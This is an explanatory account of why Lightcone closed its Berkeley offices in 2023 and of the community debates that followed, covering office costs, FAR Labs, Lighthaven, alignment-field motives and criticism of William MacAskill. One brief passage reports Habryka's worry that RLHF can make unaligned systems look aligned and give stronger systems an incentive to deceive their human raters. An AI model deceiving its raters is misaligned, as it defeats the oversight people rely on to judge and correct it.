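# Community reactions to the closure of the Lightcone Offices and to Oliver Habryka's critique of effective altruism and AI safety

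## Why Lightcone closed its Berkeley offices in March 2023

The Lightcone Offices were a free shared workspace in Berkeley, California, for people trying to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or some comparably permanent disaster. Most of them worried chiefly about advanced AI. Lightcone Infrastructure, a small non-profit, opened the offices in August 2021 and closed them on 24 March 2023. Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace explained the closure to members, saying they had come to doubt whether the community the offices served was good for the world. They then published their explanation.

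That community had two overlapping parts. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and its causes include malaria nets, farm animals and AI. Longtermists, an influential group within EA, put most weight on how the far future goes. The rationality community grew up around LessWrong, a website where people write about clear reasoning, and its members took an early interest in AI risk. People from both work in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. Habryka and Pace call all these groups and their funders "the ecosystem".

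Lightcone began as the team that Habryka founded in 2017 to revive LessWrong, and took its present name in October 2021. Habryka's announcement, *The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone Infrastructure, come work with us!* (2021), presented the new office as one of several projects that went beyond the website. He wrote that rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists had "achieved an enormous amount", and invited applications from anyone who wanted to build a campus for a thousand people. In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024), he explained that the team moved into physical space because LessWrong's users had said in interviews that difficulty finding collaborators and getting good feedback held them back more than any problem a new website feature could fix.

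The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 changed the mood. Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruist, ran FTX, which had lent customers' deposits to Alameda, a trading firm he had also founded, and Alameda lost money on them. FTX's charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, had given grants across the ecosystem, including to Lightcone. Habryka recalled in the 2024 post that FTX had also encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively, and Lightcone later returned about half of what the fund had given it.

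### The office and the order of events

Lightcone started in a WeWork because the team did not yet know whether people wanted an office, and WeWork let them open within three weeks. The team then spent about a year choosing a permanent location. Somewhat over a hundred people had more or less permanent access. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023), Habryka and Pace put the total number of users at 500 to 600, including guests and people who came to parties. Three organisations, FAR, AI Impacts and Encultured, had their main office there. In the summer of 2022, participants in SERI MATS, a mentorship programme for new alignment researchers now called MATS, joined them for two and a half months.

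The reasons for the closure came out in stages. In October 2022, a month before FTX fell, Habryka wrote a list of 17 things that were making him feel "a bunch of doom". Pace interviewed the leaders of the three resident organisations and 13 other members, for about 45 minutes each, before announcing the closure on the office's Slack on 26 January 2023. The announcement included a short statement from Habryka. When a member asked Habryka to say more about the idea that the space might be net harmful, he answered in a separate channel and pasted the October list underneath. Pace added a message of his own.

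In February Pace copied the announcement, without the longer reasoning, into LessWrong's open thread, a page for minor remarks that don't need their own post. One reader noticed a missing link and looked forward to the postmortem. A month later a colleague prodded the two of them to publish the rest, and they posted the full version on LessWrong on 14 March, the day OpenAI released GPT-4. It appeared on the EA Forum a few hours later, by then 15 March UTC. The post reached 338 points and 103 comments on LessWrong, and 243 points and 71 comments on the EA Forum. LessWrong gives some users' votes more weight than others', so its score is not a count of the people who voted.

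A Lightcone team member said in the comments that nobody on the team had felt ready to write an official account, and that they preferred to get something out. The public therefore read office chat, written quickly for colleagues who knew the background.

### Habryka's argument

Habryka's case rests on the idea that an office helps the people who use it do more of what they would have done anyway, and does not itself make AI safer. Its value therefore depended, he wrote, on the ecosystem "being roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems". If so, "pouring gas into this existing engine" and fixing its faults was among the most valuable things anyone could do, but otherwise the same help might speed up the damage the ecosystem was doing.

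Habryka said he had doubted the premise since before FTX collapsed, and the list's October date supports this. The collapse gave the doubt "a substantial boost". He thought FTX was unusual in its scale but not very unusual in its causes. He saw the same causes across the ecosystem: a somewhat deceptive relationship to the world, and a habit of pushing hard on plans because their consequences, naively added up, looked good.

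Habryka addressed the question of blame by linking to an earlier exchange of his on the EA Forum, under the short posts of a user called Quadratic Reciprocity. When someone there asserted that EA did not cause the fraud, he replied that a movement which takes credit for the giving of Dustin Moskovitz, one of its largest donors, must also take some of the blame for Bankman-Fried. He also argued more directly that EA helped cause it, since Alameda's early staff and money came largely from the movement. He quoted FTX's director of engineering, Nishad Singh, who had said before the collapse that Alameda "couldn't have taken off without EA". This is decent evidence that FTX needed EA to get started, but much weaker evidence that the rest of the movement shared FTX's habits, a claim Habryka supported mostly with his own impression.

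His next example from alignment research was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers so that it gives more of the answers people rate highly. People worried about AI risk had helped develop RLHF, and it became the central method for finetuning the leading language models, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*. Habryka guessed that it had removed an obstacle to selling AI. GPT-3 had been out for well over a year without anything like ChatGPT's success, and he thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between the two. In a LessWrong comment he linked to, he estimated ChatGPT's effect at something like $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research, the work that makes AI systems more powerful, and credited most of that to RLHF. Further down the thread, he guessed that ChatGPT had brought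 AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, 8 to 16 weeks closer. He was more worried about a race between Microsoft and Google than about the extra investment.

The October list adds two harms unrelated to investment. RLHF can make an unaligned system look aligned while it is still weak, so people stop taking the problem seriously, and it can give a stronger system an incentive to deceive its raters.

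Habryka also believed that alignment ideas, EA and the rationality community had played "a pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which he called the three leading AGI labs. He said he would feel better about a world in which none of them existed, though he felt quite uncertain about this. He had a separate worry about Anthropic, whose plan seemed to him to rest on trust in its leaders. The October list includes the more general concern that telling people about the danger of AGI seemed to have made them keen to build it, and that people who worried about AGI had produced a very substantial fraction of the progress towards it. Habryka considered another explanation, which he thought somewhat less likely, that the community attracts intelligent people who are open to strange ideas and that worrying about AGI is not what made them productive.

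Much of the rest of the list concerns whether the ecosystem could notice such mistakes. Habryka suspected that many alignment researchers were mainly trying to make their field look legitimate. Several people had told him that they thought more clearly away from Berkeley, though he did not know whether this was visible in their work. Influential people had recently asked him to delete LessWrong posts on topics such as OpenAI's lack of seriousness about alignment and the use of gene drives against malaria, or to threaten the writers with moderation. None of them had first argued the point in a comment. He also thought it was hard to get people to even consider some of the most promising ways of avoiding extinction, such as slowing AI down.

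Habryka also criticized his own work. He thought he might have narrowed what people felt able to discuss on LessWrong by making it look more respectable, and that opening the office might have entrenched a social hierarchy that had little to do with anything he valued.

Habryka did not claim to know that the ecosystem did more harm than good, but he gave the possibility "enough probability" that he could no longer justify putting Lightcone's effort and money into things that "pretty indiscriminately grow and accelerate the things around us". The word "indiscriminately" is important because a donor who distrusts half of a field can still fund the other half, while a general-purpose office helps nearly everyone it lets in, whatever they work on.

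### Pace's reasons

Pace agreed with the decision, and several of his reasons would have applied even in a healthy community. Lightcone had bought the Rose Garden Inn, a run-down Berkeley hotel that it later opened as the venue Lighthaven, and had at first planned to move the office there. Running two places took a lot of attention. Pace thought he needed to spend at least a fifth of his week in a space, and ideally half, to see how its culture was changing and what was going wrong.

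Pace also thought offices were hard to experiment with, because offering people desks mostly means promising to leave them alone. He gave SERI MATS as an example. Lightcone had hosted many participants for two and a half months each, but he would rather have met them at a four-day workshop, spent time thinking with them, and then invested further in the few who stood out. If he were starting again, he would want something closer to a continuous festival of workshops and retreats, perhaps with a small office for independent researchers.

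Pace was also disappointed by how little members did for one another. Few new projects came out of collaborations in the office, except between people who already had a long history together. He judges whether people have put their hearts into a place by whether they make songs, stories and in-jokes about it, and soon after the opening he had felt that nobody would. He named some exceptions, including Alex Mennen's maths talks and some of the teams working on shard theory, an approach to explaining how trained systems come to have values. He said he did not really know why there were so few exceptions.

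Pace was blunter than Habryka about the wider ecosystem. He wrote that money and talent were going to projects that did not seem to him to be built on integrity, truth-seeking or reducing existential risk, and he listed FTX, OpenAI, Anthropic, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the philosopher William MacAskill's career as a public intellectual. He said three older institutions that seemed to him to be built on those things had closed down or gone without support: the Future of Humanity Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for Applied Rationality. He saw little innovation in alignment research and thought fewer than a dozen people had done really great work in it.

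Careerism bothered Pace most. He thought many newcomers had come for an interesting and well-paid job among "nice nerds", or because they had noticed how freely people were handing out money. One member he interviewed said it was often hard to tell whether newcomers were curious about research or trying to learn how the rewards worked, because the questions sounded the same. Pace also remembered somebody who joined the office to look for "the next Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano", two of the best-known thinkers on alignment. When asked which of Yudkowsky's qualities they were looking for, this person admitted to not knowing much about him and explained that a colleague used the phrase.

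In the closure post, Pace described how Lightcone chose the office's members. The team invited people whose work on existential risk it respected or found exciting. It also invited people and organisations in good standing in the ecosystem, along with their staff and associates. Good standing meant things like having produced widely read research or received a large grant from FTX or Open Philanthropy, the foundation that gave away much of Moskovitz's money. The team kept out people who had broken important norms, for instance by lying or committing sexual assault, and people whom many others would find frightening or very hard to be around.

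Over the last twelve months, Pace had decided whom to admit mainly by their good standing, and was increasingly letting in people who, as far as he could tell, neither cared much about ethics nor had done any great work. A staff member defended this rule in the comments, reasoning that the office existed to support the EA community and that Lightcone could not decide alone who belonged to it. The same person also described a drawback: they had made a point of welcoming, say, the first effective altruist from some country, even without being excited about their work. Habryka regretted the exclusions more, saying he had given in to social pressure to keep out interesting but slightly awkward people, which he called "probably a terrible mistake". Pace wanted "a far more discerning boundary" around whatever he built next.

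Neither of them gave a shortage of money as a reason, though Habryka told a commenter that funding had become scarcer since FTX.

### How sure they were

Habryka and Pace were both still changing their minds when they wrote. Habryka said that he did not feel confident about the details and was doing "a bunch of broad orienting". He respected many of the people in the office, was glad of Lightcone's overall effect on the ecosystem, and expected that in many futures, perhaps most, he would return to building for this community with new conviction. Pace apologised for having drafted his message that same day and barely reread it. His interviews with members had left him more hopeful about community projects, because he had learned of more good effects of the office.

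Habryka also suspected his own motives. He thought the October list might stem partly from a more ordinary complaint: "I feel alienated by my social environment changing and becoming more professionalized". He added that people in that position often cling to a way of life that no longer fits and invent elaborate reasons for preferring it. Some items on the list fit this explanation. He felt threatened by the growing expectation that anyone contributing to alignment should have advanced machine-learning skills, and he worried about being left out of inner circles in a scene he had helped to create. But his claim about the founding of the three labs concerns what happened at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so people could check it without settling how he felt about Berkeley.

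## What tenants and observers said about losing the space

Most people who replied to Habryka and Pace wrote about the ecosystem. Only a few described using the office, or tried to estimate what it had cost and what else the money could have bought. JakubK, a LessWrong user who went through the post point by point, complained that it covered only possible harms, and thought an analysis that omits the benefits will probably reach the wrong conclusion.

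### The people who used it

Pace's interviews with members were the closest thing to a survey of users. He asked how the closure would affect them, how Lightcone could make it easier, and how they thought the ecosystem was doing. The interviews raised his opinion of the office, but *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* doesn't list the good effects members described, so readers can't judge whether that change of opinion was justified.

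Members got eight weeks' notice. Pace concluded from the interviews that this would not disrupt any SERI MATS mentorships and would give the three resident organisations time to make new plans. He offered anyone who wanted to stay an introduction to Lightcone's contact at WeWork, where a room cost $1,000 to $6,000 a month, depending on the number of desks.

A SERI MATS participant who had worked there in the summer of 2022 gave the most enthusiastic account. They estimated that they had learned more than three times as fast because they could talk to many alignment researchers and people trying to become one. They were sad to see the office go, but did not say whether closing it was a mistake. Their estimate compares the office with an earlier environment that had no alignment people, and they were in a mentorship programme while working there. Some of the gain probably came from the programme,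 and they might have got much of the rest in another building with the same people.

Another commenter, who had worked in the office since shortly after it opened, thought it had gone "less-than-optimally" and posted advice they had recently given to someone who might set up a similar space. They would choose people who are curious about agents (systems that pursue goals) over people motivated mainly by reducing AI risk, because the researchers they knew who were really curious about alignment mostly wanted to understand agents. They would also look for people who are working hard to improve themselves or help others improve. They thought each group should make up at least 60 to 70 per cent of the office, in order to set the default topics of conversation.

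The same commenter wanted very few people whose main work was strategy, forecasting or building up the field. Almost anyone can join a conversation about strategy, so just a few such people can turn every lunch into one. The commenter thought this was one of the main things that had gone wrong at Lightcone.

The commenter also suggested charging for desks, even if grants covered most of the price. They argued that a free office always has a queue, so places end up going to people with status, and somebody has to keep turning others away. They believed that this had burned out the Lightcone team. If members had to pay for guests beyond a small allowance, the staff would have far fewer people to refuse.

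One reader strongly disagreed with the advice on selection because it would tie AI safety research to one way of thinking about the problem. Another replied that the advice made sense for one office, perhaps a smaller one, among several. A third accepted that an office could focus on one research agenda, with perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of its people working on strategy. But this commenter warned that if nobody in a group was working out how its technical work would reduce risk, the group might not notice that the work was useless. The same commenter thought the field had too little strategy work and would have been happy with some spaces where 70 per cent of people did it.

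Nobody in this exchange had evidence beyond their own experience, and their disagreement about strategy is about what an office is for. The occupant wanted good research conversations, while the last critic wanted the research aimed at the right thing. The occupant also warned that the quality an office selects for must not be another name for competence or prestige, and that there should be impressive people it would turn down. That advice is sound whichever of them is right. Lightcone had admitted people largely by their standing in the ecosystem, which is close to what the occupant warned against.

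### What the office cost

The closure post put the office's monthly costs at $70,000 for rent, about $35,000 for food and drink, and about $5,000 for contractors. It also estimated Lightcone staff time at $75,000 a year, or $6,250 a month. The total is $116,250 a month, or just under $1.4 million a year.

JakubK counted the yearly staff cost as a monthly one and arrived at totals of $185,000 a month and $2.22 million a year. Another reader, on the EA Forum, listed the costs in a table and repeated both totals, although the table's staff line had the correct figure of $6,250 a month. The table's last column, which covers a year and a half, correctly adds up to about $2.09 million.

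Habryka responded to the table by saying the true figure was higher. Lightcone had rented two floors for five or six months, which brought the rent to about $140,000 a month, and food had cost more too. He guessed the total was closer to $3 million, or about $167,000 a month over eighteen months. That looks generously rounded up, since the second floor's rent adds at most $420,000, and even doubling the food bill for six months would add another $210,000, for a total of about $2.7 million. Lightcone had also bought furniture, which the team estimated cost roughly $136,000, and expected to reuse about half of it.

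Lightcone thought it had paid about one and a half times the rent it needed to, in exchange for the flexibility of a WeWork. A normal lease would have cost perhaps $23,000 a month less.

JakubK wondered whether cost had influenced the decision, suggesting that the office might have done some good but not enough to justify the money. Pace didn't think cost had much to do with it and expected that Open Philanthropy would have kept paying. He had wanted to leave mainly because he thought the team could do something greater with its time. Habryka had a much stronger reason to stop, as Pace understood it, because he doubted that the office was improving the world at all.

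Another commenter used JakubK's figure to argue that the money could have done more elsewhere. They assumed that 30 people worked in the office full-time and that each would have got a third less done without it, so the office added the work of ten people. They claimed that a funder could pay for the salary, lodging and desk of 50 people in Europe for $185,000 a month, and that these people would otherwise not be working on AI risk. The commenter admitted that they would need longer to get going, and offered to start with five people for $20,000 a month and reach 50 by the end of the year.

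The comparison implies that each European worker costs $3,700 a month, so readers can easily redo it with better figures for the office. The last column below shows how many full-time occupants the office would have needed to break even, if each gained as much from it as the commenter assumed.

| Monthly cost of the office | European workers for the same money | Occupants needed to match them |
|---|---|---|
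| $185,000 (JakubK's figure) | 50 | 150 |
| $116,250 (the post's figures) | 31 | 94 |
| $167,000 (Habryka's total) | 45 | 135 |

The correction narrows the gap, but the comparison still favors Europe by three or four to one on the commenter's assumptions. Far fewer people could have been in the office all day than had permanent access to it. Lightcone's furniture estimate includes about 40 desks, which suggests that 30 full-time workers was a reasonable guess, unless WeWork supplied many more desks.

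In his reply, Pace criticized the other side of the comparison. He thought that people who receive free money take it, nominally try to please whoever gave it to them, and usually produce nothing, or noise. He wasn't surprised that someone could find 50 people to take the money, but he thought it was much harder to get them to do specific, difficult things. He said SERI MATS scholars had tried to do something useful by writing good LessWrong posts, but only a few had written great ones. He guessed that a funder who selected much more strictly could save a lot of the money and keep 80 per cent of the value.

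This is a good objection to counting researchers, since one excellent researcher can be worth more than 50 poor ones. But Pace also said that a free office, too, is only worthwhile where good teams are already at work and the incentives are already good. Habryka had closed the office because he doubted this. If he was right about the ecosystem, Pace's argument counts against both the office and Europe, rather than favouring the office.

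Pace also denied that the office had taken money from other projects. For a long time, he said, two multi-billion-dollar funders had wanted to pay for more work on existential risk than they could find. The commenter believed that useful work was going undone for lack of funds. Pace's description fits most of the office's life better than it fits the spring of 2023, when one of the big funders had just collapsed. Lightcone asked the public for donations that June, and Habryka told readers of the appeal that it had made massive cuts since its year of heavy support from FTX.

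### FAR Labs

A commenter on the LessWrong post asked Habryka and Pace what the closure was supposed to change. The commenter believed that the organisations in the office had raised the money for a new office within a few weeks, from the same funders that supported Lightcone, so their work would continue much as before.

FAR's records largely support this. FAR, now called FAR.AI, is a non-profit that does AI safety research. According to *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space*, it opened a shared office in downtown Berkeley in March 2023, the month the Lightcone Offices closed. Open Philanthropy, which had also been a main funder of Lightcone, recommended $280,000 for the office. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, dates the first support to the same month.

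Several of the old tenants moved into FAR Labs. By the end of the year it had about 40 members and housed FAR itself, AI Impacts, MATS and some independent researchers, according to *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023). Encultured, the third resident organisation, is not on that list.

The new office was much smaller. About six months after opening, it had around 30 members, most of them from four organisations, and FAR did not invite applications from the public until then. So even if every early member had come from Lightcone, more than two thirds of the people with permanent access to the Lightcone Offices had to find somewhere else. Staff of established organisations lost little by the closure, but independent researchers and people who used to drop in as guests may have lost much more, and they hardly appear in the discussion.

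FAR Labs also charged its members. In its announcement, FAR said the space ran at cost or a slight loss and that it wanted members' fees to cover everything eventually. Open Philanthropy later granted $1.7 million over three years, or about $47,000 a month, two fifths of what the Lightcone Offices cost by the closure post's figures. FAR Labs has not grown much since. *Co-working Space Manager*, a job advertisement FAR was running in 2025, mentions just over 40 people. According to its current *Programs* page, FAR offers visitors up to four weeks free and prices longer memberships to cover operating costs. It still provides lunch and dinner daily.

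Habryka feared that shared offices speed up the wrong work. If they do, closing this one did not slow that work for long, though Lightcone's staff and reputation no longer supported it. That may have been all Habryka wanted, since he had said he could no longer justify spending Lightcone's own effort and money on the office. Some readers, however, thought the post announced something bigger.

*AI safety undervalues founders*, written later by one of the leaders of MATS, points out that grantmakers and other influential people spend time at Berkeley offices such as FAR Labs and Constellation, and that founders without access to these offices are at a disadvantage. It credits a Lightcone workshop in the winter of 2021–22 with the contacts and good impressions that helped MATS grow. Habryka worried about this same kind of access. An office where newcomers can impress grantmakers is valuable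 to those who get in, but it also gives the people who decide on admission a lot of influence over who gets funded.

### Why build Lighthaven?

Each year, LessWrong users review older posts and vote on which have lasted. In the review of 2023 posts, one reviewer was "very confused" that Lightcone had called its offices possibly harmful in early 2023 but was putting so much into Lighthaven in early 2025. Lighthaven seemed to the reviewer like a more expensive version of the same thing, and they wondered whether Lightcone had decided that the ecosystem was fine after all.

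Habryka replied that Lighthaven and the offices were quite different. Lighthaven charges for most things, which he thought made people's behaviour around the team "a lot less weird and sycophantic". He had come to believe that Lightcone should charge wherever it could, even if some worthwhile arrangements fell through. Lighthaven also mostly hosts programmes and events, and has only 10 to 20 permanent residents, including Lightcone's own staff, compared with more than a hundred at the offices. Habryka felt good about supporting everyone in the smaller group, but thought that supporting everyone who had used the offices would probably still be net bad. He added that Lighthaven was less insular because its big events bring in people from neighbouring communities.

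Pace said the team's first attempt at a physical space had been an investment in an ecosystem it came to regret supporting, but the team had never concluded that such spaces were unimportant. He thought Lighthaven had turned out close to the continuous festival he had imagined in the closure post.

When an earlier MATS cohort came to the Lightcone Offices, a member of Lightcone's staff spent a couple of weeks adding and furnishing a second floor, hired another person to help, and later had to close the floor down. MATS paid nothing for this. But for a later cohort at Lighthaven, MATS agreed to pay well over $100,000 for two and a half buildings for two months, which the staff member considered a good deal for Lightcone.

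Lighthaven was expensive even though Lightcone charged for its use. In June 2023 Lightcone expected to earn about $1 million in rent over the following year and to pay about as much in interest on the property. By its fundraising appeal in late 2024, it had spent $7 million to $8 million on renovation and lost about $1.5 million running the site. Part of the renovation money came from a loan, and Lightcone hoped that the property had kept much of its value. It estimated that the offices would have cost about $2 million over the same period, so choosing Lighthaven had left it around $2.5 million worse off, not counting any rise in property prices. That estimate values the site at $20 million. Lightcone thought an ordinary hotel buyer might pay only $15 million, which would make the difference $7.5 million.

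The small number of residents is the part of Habryka's answer that best meets the reviewer's question. Choosing 10 or 20 people he believes in directly remedies the indiscriminate help he complained of in 2023, provided the group stays small. In 2025 he expected it to grow very slowly. One of the team was less cautious in a comment in *The Lighthaven Campus is open for bookings*, looking forward to more and more people working there and to Lighthaven becoming "the center of a bustling community".

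Charging is a weaker answer. It keeps out people who want something only because it is free, and it spares the staff from refusing them, as the long-term occupant had predicted. But it does not keep out a well-funded organisation that is doing harm, and the organisations Habryka worried about most were among the best funded. Lightcone gives a discount to projects it thinks are good for the world and rents to many others to cover its costs. A critic on the EA Forum who argued against donating to Lightcone objected that Lighthaven had hosted an event where Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke.

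Lightcone used to spend donors' money on whoever was in the office, whereas Lighthaven's paying customers cover some of the cost of LessWrong and of the residents Habryka chose. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the customers do there and whether they would otherwise have rented another venue. In 2025 the customers still included MATS, the programme Pace cited in 2023 as his example of investing in too many people before getting to know them.

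## Arguments over EA institutions and the alignment research field

Much of the argument in both comment sections was about the people and organisations the office had helped. Researchers on LessWrong disputed how much of the alignment field was really trying to solve the alignment problem. The longest thread on the EA Forum was about William MacAskill, who had become the public face of EA.

### "Make alignment seem legit"

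Habryka believed that a "really substantial fraction" of alignment researchers were mainly trying to make their field look legitimate, and that capable people noticed this and felt deceived. He also thought this focus on legitimacy had made discussion within the field worse, because researchers argued about the side effects of work instead of whether it helped align AI.

In the comments on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, a reader called Thomas guessed that only 10 to 20 per cent of the field fitted this description. Thomas thought that Redwood, MIRI, Conjecture, Anthropic's interpretability team and most independent researchers were trying to make progress, and that the Center for AI Safety and Open Philanthropy were among those working on legitimacy. Thomas split the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind between the two groups, and added that most people who weren't trying to solve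 alignment were open about it.

Habryka replied that about 70 per cent of the field, measured by funding and full-time staff, was working on gaining legitimacy for the field. He included all of DeepMind in that share, though he thought its people meant well. He also disagreed about independent researchers. He said the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA fund where he had helped give out grants, had supported more people who planned to seek legitimacy for the field than people who planned to work on the problem directly. Seeking legitimacy was also the most common reason he saw for taking a PhD.

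Rohin Shah, who worked on alignment at DeepMind, agreed that some of its safety work, especially his own, aimed at legitimacy. He defended that aim as worthwhile, but found it "pretty wild" to put all of DeepMind's work in that category. He went through a list of the alignment teams' projects and found only one that was mainly aimed at legitimacy, a collection of examples of goal misgeneralisation. This happens when a system learns a goal that works in training and then pursues the wrong thing in a new setting. He estimated that about 10 per cent of the teams' effort went towards legitimacy, and that the share had been about 20 per cent while that project was running.

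Shah suspected that the underlying disagreement was about whether DeepMind's experiments were useful. He thought they were, but expected that Habryka and many others considered them basically useless. Someone who expects an experiment to teach researchers nothing will naturally look for another reason the researchers ran it.

The estimate astonished Habryka. He remembered Shah saying that he and most of the people he worked with at DeepMind spent basically all their time showing that the problem was hard and convincing colleagues that it was real. Habryka also said he had been talking about motives. He argued that people who want to persuade their colleagues will do some alignment research along the way, so a list of their projects would not show why they did it.

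Shah thought he had probably made the remark while working on goal misgeneralisation, and that "most people I work with" referred to his collaborators on that project. Habryka agreed that this was the most likely explanation and said there was a decent chance he had taken the phrase to mean the rest of the safety team. Shah didn't see how anyone could measure motives, but guessed that persuasion would account for between 10 and 50 per cent.

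Habryka therefore lost his main evidence about DeepMind, a conversation he had probably misunderstood. But Shah's answer about motives was much more compatible with Habryka's view than Shah's answer about effort had been. At the top of Shah's range, persuasion would account for nearly half of the teams' motivation.

Other readers were unsure what the phrase covered. One had thought Habryka meant people who want alignment to feel high-status so that their own careers are safe, but he and Shah seemed to be discussing people who explain the field to other AI researchers. This reader wanted some people to do that. Habryka said he had meant to include explaining the field, and that it was reasonable for someone in the field to do. He objected to most of the field doing it, and thought people slipped easily from explaining into seeking status.

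Another commenter gave examples: funding professors who describe their work as alignment, writing papers that tie AI risk to problems academics already accept, and leaving out the fear that AI will literally kill everyone. The commenter thought each had something good at its core but had backfired wherever people used it to avoid the hard parts of the subject, because this made it easier for AI companies to tell false stories about how much they cared.

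They also disagreed about who belonged to the field. One reader suspected that Habryka had counted two groups that Thomas had left out: people who took a grant, went off to do a PhD and never contributed to alignment, and most of Anthropic's staff who build more powerful models. The reader guessed that this explained 10 to 30 per cent of the gap between the two estimates, or 5 to 18 of the 50 to 60 percentage points.

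It could explain more than that, because Habryka was counting money and staff. In the closure post, Pace described Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as getting orders of magnitude more funding and talent than the field's better-known thinkers. If Pace was right, the answer depends heavily on whether Anthropic's model-builders count as alignment researchers and, if they do, on why they build models. Habryka thought they built them more for influence than for research.

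These percentages are all estimates rather than measurements. Thomas sorted organisations, Shah added up effort on projects, and Habryka guessed at what people wanted. The exchange gives good reason to doubt that nearly all of DeepMind's safety work was for show, but it doesn't establish whether the figure for the whole field is closer to 20 per cent or 70.

### The charge against MacAskill

A reader on the EA Forum, who had seen MacAskill's talks and thought him a good advocate, asked why Pace objected to MacAskill's career as a public intellectual. Habryka replied at length. He had worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), one of the movement's central organisations, with one layer of management between him and MacAskill. He wrote that over eight years he had seen about a dozen cases in which MacAskill sacrificed the health of the community and "something like epistemic integrity"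 to gain popularity and prestige.

Habryka later talked with MacAskill about their time at CEA and posted a partial retraction in the same thread. The table compares his main charges in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* with what he wrote afterwards.

| Habryka's charge | After talking with MacAskill |
|---|---|
| As chief executive of CEA, MacAskill handed the job to a colleague and spent about half a year on book tours and meeting rich and important people. | Habryka no longer thought he had been absent. MacAskill had been working on a merger with Giving What We Can, another EA group, and on staffing, fundraising and outreach. |
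| CEA refocused on EA Funds, a way of donating through the movement, because a simple product about money would help it get into the start-up programme Y Combinator. | MacAskill said CEA had applied with general community building and chose EA Funds later. Habryka still thought it a bad decision, but a less worrying one. |
| CEA was in terrible shape for years, and MacAskill did nothing about it and often made it worse. | Habryka now leaned more towards thinking that others had taken advantage of MacAskill. |
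| His book *Doing Good Better* misled readers about how EA had picked its causes, and *What We Owe the Future* misunderstood AI risk. | No change. |
| He presented himself as EA's leader but took no part in its debates. | No change. |
| He publicly endorsed Bankman-Fried several times, despite many warnings. | No change. |

Habryka said that most of the corrections mattered little to his overall judgement. He and MacAskill agreed that people MacAskill had hired and supervised had probably lied to them both, and Habryka held MacAskill substantially responsible for that too.

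The corrections matter more than Habryka acknowledged, because they concern his charges about CEA, where readers had most reason to defer to him as a former employee. The corrected version relies largely on MacAskill's own account, so it may also be wrong. The remaining criticism is mostly of public conduct, such as the books and the endorsements, which readers can judge without having worked at CEA.

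The endorsements are the most serious of these. MacAskill wrote in *William MacAskill's Shortform* that he had no idea Bankman-Fried was misusing customers' money and that, even in hindsight, he did not think he had had reason to suspect it. But he wished he had been far less trusting, and said he would be slower in future to infer integrity from signs of moral commitment such as veganism or a credible plan to give away a fortune.

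This doesn't fully answer Habryka, who had accused MacAskill of ignoring warnings, not of knowing about the fraud. But others besides MacAskill were impressed by such signs. Pace told JakubK that Bankman-Fried had gained his standing partly through his years in the community and his "sophisticated ethical views", including veganism. Pace expected that the Lightcone Offices would have let Bankman-Fried in if they had existed five years earlier.

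### Motive, tone and conduct

One commenter, who Habryka guessed knew MacAskill better than he did, agreed that CEA had been badly run but didn't believe MacAskill was after status. They said MacAskill often found leadership, interviews and meetings with important people stressful, did them from a sense of duty, and would rather live as an academic. They thought the dispute was really about how much EA should value broad appeal compared with saying what it thinks even when that looks bad, and that Habryka put unusually high weight on the latter.

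Habryka replied that duty and prestige-seeking are compatible. In his experience, people seek prestige mostly because it seems useful for another goal, and only partly because they enjoy it. He said he did not know why MacAskill acted as he did, and that he mostly just saw the consequences.

A commenter called Ubuntu had read the original charge differently, as an accusation of selfishness. They said Habryka could have described "book tours" and meetings with wealthy people as promoting EA books and raising money, including for organisations like his. They found it hard to believe that MacAskill had done nothing at all about CEA's problems, and said he commented on the EA Forum a fair amount. They thought many people had found Habryka's comment "shockingly unprofessional" because it was one EA leader criticising another who was already having a hard time, and suggested that he have somebody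 check his tone before posting.

Another commenter thought it better to judge and punish people by their behaviour, whatever their intentions. Habryka agreed. He thought it quite plausible that Bankman-Fried had meant well too, and said that everyone he had met in the EA or rationality communities who caused harm had a story about why they were doing good. He rejected Ubuntu's idea of professionalism. He also said that many others shared his opinions of MacAskill, but only he had published them.

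The reply about conduct is a good answer to the defence from duty, since a leader who misleads people for a good cause still misleads them. But it makes accuracy about conduct more important, and Habryka had just got some of it wrong. In his original comment he had also made a claim about motive, writing that CEA chose EA Funds explicitly to get into Y Combinator and not for its impact. MacAskill's account contradicts this. Habryka did advise readers to discount what he said, because disgruntled former employees are not rare.

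### Whose ideas sped up AI?

David objected that Pace had ranked CEA and MacAskill below MIRI, CFAR and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. MIRI studies alignment, and CFAR ran workshops on reasoning. David had been a philosopher at Oxford when Giving What We Can was starting, and he warned readers of a tribal bias.

David argued that this made no sense if Habryka and Pace were right about AI. They thought that people worried about AI risk had helped speed up AI, and MIRI, CFAR and FHI had done much to spread that worry. So Habryka and Pace should blame those three organizations first, and blame MacAskill's public career only to the extent that it had spread the organizations' ideas. CEA and MacAskill had also helped build the parts of EA that had worked, namely campaigns for farm animals and charities in poor countries. Donations to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides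 bed nets, had saved many lives.

One reader replied that David had misread Pace's complaint, which was about who received the resources that Lightcone put into the ecosystem and whether they shared Pace's values. The reader did not think Pace was accusing MacAskill of active harm. The reader also doubted that MacAskill had taken his views on AI from MIRI and the others, because *What We Owe the Future* gives a low probability of disaster.

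David thought this pointed to the real disagreement. He thought EA had some impressive achievements, while the rationalists had few that an outsider could recognise, apart from inspiring some talented people to go into AI research, which Habryka and Pace thought was probably very bad. He granted that the rationalists could fairly reply that they at least hadn't produced FTX.

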